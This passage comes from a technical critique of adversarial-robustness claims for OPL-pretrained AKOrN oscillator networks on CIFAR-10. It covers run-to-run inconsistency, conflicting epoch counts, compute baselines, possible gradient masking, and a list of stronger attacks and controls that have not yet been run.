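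Results also vary between apparently identical runs. Two rows of the extended table list the same settings, including $N = 2$, but one network has 87.91% clean and 75.85% robust accuracy, while the other has 89.61% and 30.13%. Either some unlisted setting differed, or training sometimes produces a network that is far easier to attack. In the second case, the standard deviation of 0.76 points over five runs would make training look more stable than it is.

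The length of pretraining is uncertain too. The main text and the training command give 400 epochs, but one passage in the appendix gives 700. In the extended table, the 700-epoch run matches the headline clean accuracy of 86.81% and has 77.66% robust accuracy. A 400-epoch run with the same settings has 87.20% clean accuracy and 74.20% robust accuracy. But the published operation count fits 400 epochs.

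Savings in computation also depend on the baseline. OPL takes 358 times fewer operations than training Bartoldson and colleagues' largest network, but 3.4 times as many as training AKOrN the ordinary way. One-step adversarial training would probably take less computation than OPL, but nobody seems to have reported a result for it on AKOrN.

### The deterministic version

Fixing the oscillators' starting directions is the simplest way to make OPL easier to evaluate. Habibi and colleagues trained one such network, with slightly different pretraining settings, and reported 85.25% clean and 76.81% robust accuracy. The high robust accuracy therefore does not depend on randomness at test time, but the update rule could still mask the gradients.

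They state that the robust accuracies in that table follow the main paper's protocol, AutoAttack-rand. They give no result for standard AutoAttack, although all four of its attacks can be run on a deterministic network. The difference between the two can be large, as it was for Croce and Hein's network with very large logits.

A deterministic network could also qualify for RobustBench, which excludes randomised ones. According to the benchmark's README (copy on Ecosyste.ms), randomness often makes gradient attacks harder without making a model substantially more robust.

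### Independent evidence and missing tests

No independent team seems to have published a stronger attack on AKOrN or OPL. Habibi and colleagues report 64.98% for AKOrN, almost the same as the 64.9% reported by its developers, Miyato and colleagues. But both teams used AutoAttack with averaging over random draws, so neither result would reveal a weakness that this attack misses. Miyato and colleagues have presented adversarial robustness as one of AKOrN's strengths, but on their poster they claim robustness only to "random and natural perturbations". *Neuroscience-Inspired Encoding and Learning*, an abstract for NeurIPS 2025, proposes the same combination of AKOrN and PhiNet and lists robustness without adversarial training as an aim, but gives no attack results.

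Pretraining raises AKOrN's mean accuracy on natural corruptions (CIFAR-10-C) from 80.69% to 82.61%. This 1.92-point gain is about the same as the gain on clean images, so pretraining makes the network slightly more accurate in general and adds little specific resistance to corruption.

Habibi and colleagues have released their code, and they trained everything on a single graphics card, so other researchers can run the missing tests:

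- **Standard AutoAttack on the deterministic network**, with all four attacks and the full test set.
- **Transfer from closer relatives.** The four-dimensional version and the version without the projection have almost the same architecture and usable gradients. They should be better sources of adversarial examples than a ResNet-50.
- **Direct attacks that start from the transferred images.** If the attack keeps the best image it has found, its success rate can't fall below that of the transfer attack, apart from random variation between runs.
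- **More draws and more steps.** For the randomised network, the evaluator should use more than 20 draws, continue PGD past 100 steps and add targeted losses.
- **Larger budgets.** The published sweep varies the number of steps but not ε.
- **A planted adversarial example**, using the method of Zimmermann and colleagues, to check that the attack can find one through the oscillator updates.
- **Training controls.** These include AKOrN trained on labels for at least 800 epochs, a noise-trained ResNet, and AKOrN with one-step adversarial training.
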